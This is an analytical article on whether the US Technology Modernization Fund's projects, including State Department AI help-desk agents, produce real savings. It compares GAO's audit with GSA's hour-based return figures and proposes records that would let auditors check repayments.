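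The schedule also limits how much anyone can learn before the next round of funding decisions, because most of the expected savings depend on what happens between 2027 and 2031. Until then, auditors may be unable to tell a project that will save a great deal from one that will save nothing.

### Savings that GAO doesn't count

GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, objected in a letter to GAO that separating cost savings from cost avoidance "understates the full financial benefit", because agencies also avoided spending "significant amounts of money", according to Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026). He added that cost savings can be hard to capture, and that agencies had reported time savings, better security and other improvements. GAO agreed that the total would be higher if it included these benefits, but said the law requires it to report cost savings.

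Forst has a point, especially about security. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) credits the Department of Education's $20 million security project with avoiding $2 million to $4.5 million in costs for each potential breach. The project would pay for itself within about ten years if it prevented one breach a year, but would avoid only $200,000 to $450,000 a year if it prevented one every ten years. Prevented breaches can't be observed, so the project's value depends mostly on an assumption about how often breaches would have occurred without it.

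The same report lists project benefits that sound like ordinary cost savings, including $300,000 a year on support for remote access and $520,000 a year from moving networks. But GAO's audit does not list Education among the agencies that realized savings. The department may have spent the money on other security work, or it may not have reported the savings to GAO.

The gap is much bigger for a customs project. GSA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, says that Customs and Border Protection is saving $30 million a year in operating costs from a $15 million investment. GovCIO Media & Research's *TMF Pushes Agencies to Prove Value of Cloud Modernization* (2026) reports that Posilkin cited the same numbers in June, along with a 75% fall in call center inquiries. If the savings figure is right, this one project saves more than twice as much each year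 as GAO found for the entire fund since 2018.

GAO lists the customs project as complete, but not among the 11 projects with realized savings or the completed projects that expected savings. Perhaps the $30 million is what the old systems would have cost if customs had kept expanding them, which would make it closer to cost avoidance. But "operating costs" sounds like money that customs used to spend and no longer does. GSA could settle this by publishing the program's operating budget before and after the change. If the budget fell by $30 million, the fund has a much better record than the audit suggests.

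### The 378 million hours

Posilkin's figures are far larger than either of these. Will reported that Posilkin said in August that the fund's projects saved 378 million hours and produced $12 billion in return on investment in fiscal 2024 alone. The $12 billion is almost 900 times the cost savings that GAO found over seven years.

The fund doesn't seem to have published how it calculated either number. The best clue is in GSA's budget request, which cites an analysis that found a return of 12 times the investment "in Federal labor hours saved alone". The fund had invested about $1 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, and 12 times that is $12 billion, or about $32 for each of the 378 million hours. GSA therefore most likely estimated the hours saved, multiplied them by an hourly rate of about $32, and compared the result with everything the fund had ever invested. If so, the $12 billion is the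 value of federal workers' time, and the Treasury may have recovered none of it.

The 378 million hours are hard to believe if they belong to federal employees. They equal about 182,000 full-time jobs, or roughly 9% of a civilian workforce of two million. The fund had 63 investments at the time, many of them unfinished. Its *Our impact* page lists 50,000 staff hours saved a year for a project at USAID, and saving 378 million hours in a year would take more than 7,500 projects of that size.

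The total is more plausible if it includes the public's time, though GSA should not then call it federal labor hours. Posilkin has counted the public's time elsewhere. A $7.4 million project at Veterans Affairs would save veterans more than 2,000 years, he said, according to FedScoop's *AI can save veterans’ time, but TMF head says reauthorization needed* (2026). If those are calendar years, they come to about 17.5 million hours, and 22 such projects would be enough to reach the total. The fund also supports Login.gov, a sign-in service with tens of millions of users, where saving a few minutes per visit adds up quickly.

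The period the figure covers is also unclear. Posilkin gave it for one fiscal year, while a January opinion piece in the Washington Examiner gave the same 378 million hours as the fund's total so far, crediting GSA. An estimate of savings over several future years could produce a similar number.

Saving veterans time is a good use of public money, perhaps a better one than cutting software costs, but it doesn't repay the fund. In August, Posilkin expected to publish the fiscal 2025 figures within "the next month or so", but they do not appear to have come out by December 5. When it publishes them, the fund should separate employees' hours from the public's and say which hours it measured and which it forecast.

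GovCIO Media & Research's *TMF Tightens Scrutiny as Agencies Prove Modernization ROI* reports that Posilkin, the fund's director, favors evidence of faster work and benefits to users over hypothetical long-term savings. That is sensible given how the long-term estimates have turned out. But GSA is also pushing for full repayment, so a project can now satisfy Posilkin by speeding up a service and still leave its agency having to find the money to repay GSA.

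### What an hour is worth

A problem with State's forecast is that it implies an hour saved by the new agents could be worth over four times as much as an hour saved by StateChat.

| Forecast | Value | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund-wide figure for fiscal 2024 | $12 billion | 378 million | About $32 |
| StateChat, 2026 | $94 million | Nearly 2 million | About $47 |
| State's agents, first year | $15 million | More than 100,000 | Up to $150 |
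| State's agents, second year | $20 million | More than 100,000 | Up to $200 |

At $150 an hour, a full-time year of work is worth $312,000, and at $200 it is worth $416,000. Help-desk staff do not cost that much. The 100,000-hour forecast is also for when the agents are fully running, which may not be in the first year. If they save fewer hours that year, the implied value of each hour is even higher.

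At StateChat's rate of $47 an hour, State would need about 319,000 hours to reach $15 million and 426,000 to reach $20 million. Both figures are "more than 100,000," but someone who expected even 319,000 hours would be unlikely to describe them that way.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different people. The 100,000 hours are for help-desk staff and policy teams, while the $15 million may also include the employees who call the help desk. An employee who can't log in for an hour loses that hour even if the technician spends only ten minutes on the problem. Spread over State's 80,000 employees, the missing 219,000 hours come to less than three hours each per year, which is plausible. The agents that employees build for themselves could also account for some of the difference.

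Part of the gap may also come from the rates. If contractors staff the help desk, the fund may have used their companies' billing rates, which include overhead and profit. The $47 an hour may also be too low for diplomats abroad, because the government pays for their housing and travel. Canceled software or contracts are a less likely explanation, because the fund describes the $15 million as time savings. Somebody may also have made a mistake. State could clear this up by publishing the number of hours, whose hours they are and the rate it used.

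The environmental platform's promised savings, by contrast, are given in hours with no dollar value. At $47 an hour, the 1.8 million hours would be worth about $85 million a year, more than eight times the cost of the whole project. But if they include farmers' time, or time that USDA's new rules had already saved, much of that value can't help repay the fund. The platform can help repay it only if it further reduces USDA's own workload and USDA then spends less on staff or contractors.

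### Could the savings cover the repayments?

The table shows how many saved staff hours, at $47 an hour, each agency would have to turn into lower spending each year to repay its full award from time savings alone. The calculation assumes five equal yearly payments.

| Project | Yearly repayment | Hours needed | Equivalent full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's agents | $3.5 million | 74,000 | 35 |
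| Environmental platform | $2.0 million | 43,000 | 20 |
| Payroll system | $10.5 million | 223,000 | 107 |
| Airline complaints | $0.8 million | 16,000 | 8 |

The environmental platform looks safest on this measure. It would pay for itself even if USDA turned only 2.4% of the promised hours into lower spending. The department should also save money by switching off the ten old systems, and those savings are easier to verify than hours. USDA's two completed projects reached about 60% and 70% of their targets, and a similar result would be more than enough here. But if some of the ten systems stay on because one agency still needs them, USDA could repeat the mistake Veterans Affairs made with its licenses.

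State would have to turn almost three-quarters of its 100,000 hours into lower spending. Those hours are equivalent to 48 jobs, so it would have to leave about 35 jobs empty or cut help-desk contracts by the same amount. Since State isn't trying to replace anybody, much of the time will probably go into other work. AI companies also usually charge by use, so the bill will grow as the agents handle more requests.

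The airline project probably can't repay its award from sorting alone. Sorting might free roughly 4,300 hours a year, only about a quarter of what the department needs, and employees would spend some of that time checking the results. Faster records requests would add some hours, but probably not 12,000. The project's benefits are better service and, if the department acts on what it finds, better enforcement. Those may be worth $3.8 million, and partial repayment would be more honest than forecasting savings that nobody believes.

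The payroll system's savings are the hardest to judge, because the promised "millions" could mean $2 million over ten years or $20 million a year. Most of the savings would have to come from switching off the mainframe, not from reducing staff hours. Avoiding a missed payday for 590,000 people may be a better reason to fund the system than any cost saving, and if so, the fund could give that as its reason.

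### Records that would settle the question

All four agencies could start collecting the evidence now, before the new systems replace the old process. It will be much harder to reconstruct in 2029, when the people who remember that process may have left.

| Project | Baseline | Staffing and spending | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's agents | Requests per month and median minutes spent on each | Help-desk jobs, contract costs and fees for AI models | Wrong actions, and the time staff spend fixing them |
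| Environmental platform | Applications and staff hours at each level of review, after the 2025 rule change but before launch | Reviewers, contractors and the shutdown date of each old system | Projects wrongly cleared or wrongly held back |
| Payroll system | Yearly cost per employee paid | Cost of both systems, including licenses, and the fees customers pay | Wrong or late paychecks |
| Airline complaints | Median days to spot a trend and to answer a records request in early 2026 | Hours spent on sorting and on investigations | Misfiled complaints and personal details released by mistake |

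The baseline matters most for measuring the time savings. If State records that its technicians spent an average of 20 minutes on each request in 2026 and 12 minutes in 2028, anyone can calculate the hours saved. State would also need to record the kinds of request, because agents will take the easy ones first and leave technicians with problems that take longer. The technicians' average could then rise even though the agents are saving time.

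Staffing and spending records show what happened to those hours. If the help desk has as many people as before and answers requests twice as quickly, State has paid for better service. If it has fewer people and the same budget, State has spent the money on something else and should be able to say what. The same report should include error rates, because a faster system hasn't saved the government anything if its errors create work for another office.

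Repayments are the easiest records to check, but they are weak evidence of savings. GSA repaid its whole award for NewPay even though the project failed, and HUD owes its repayments whether or not leaving the mainframe saved money. The fund should therefore publish the amount, date and source account of each payment. Money from the replaced system's budget would suggest that the project produced real savings, while money from an unrelated program would suggest that it didn't.

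Someone also has to check whether the savings appear. GAO warned in July that its audit would be the last under the 2017 law if Congress did not renew the fund's authority. The stopgap extended that authority only until December 11. If it then lapses for good, the required audits could end just before most of the savings fall due, so Congress should keep the reporting requirement even if it lets the fund stop investing.
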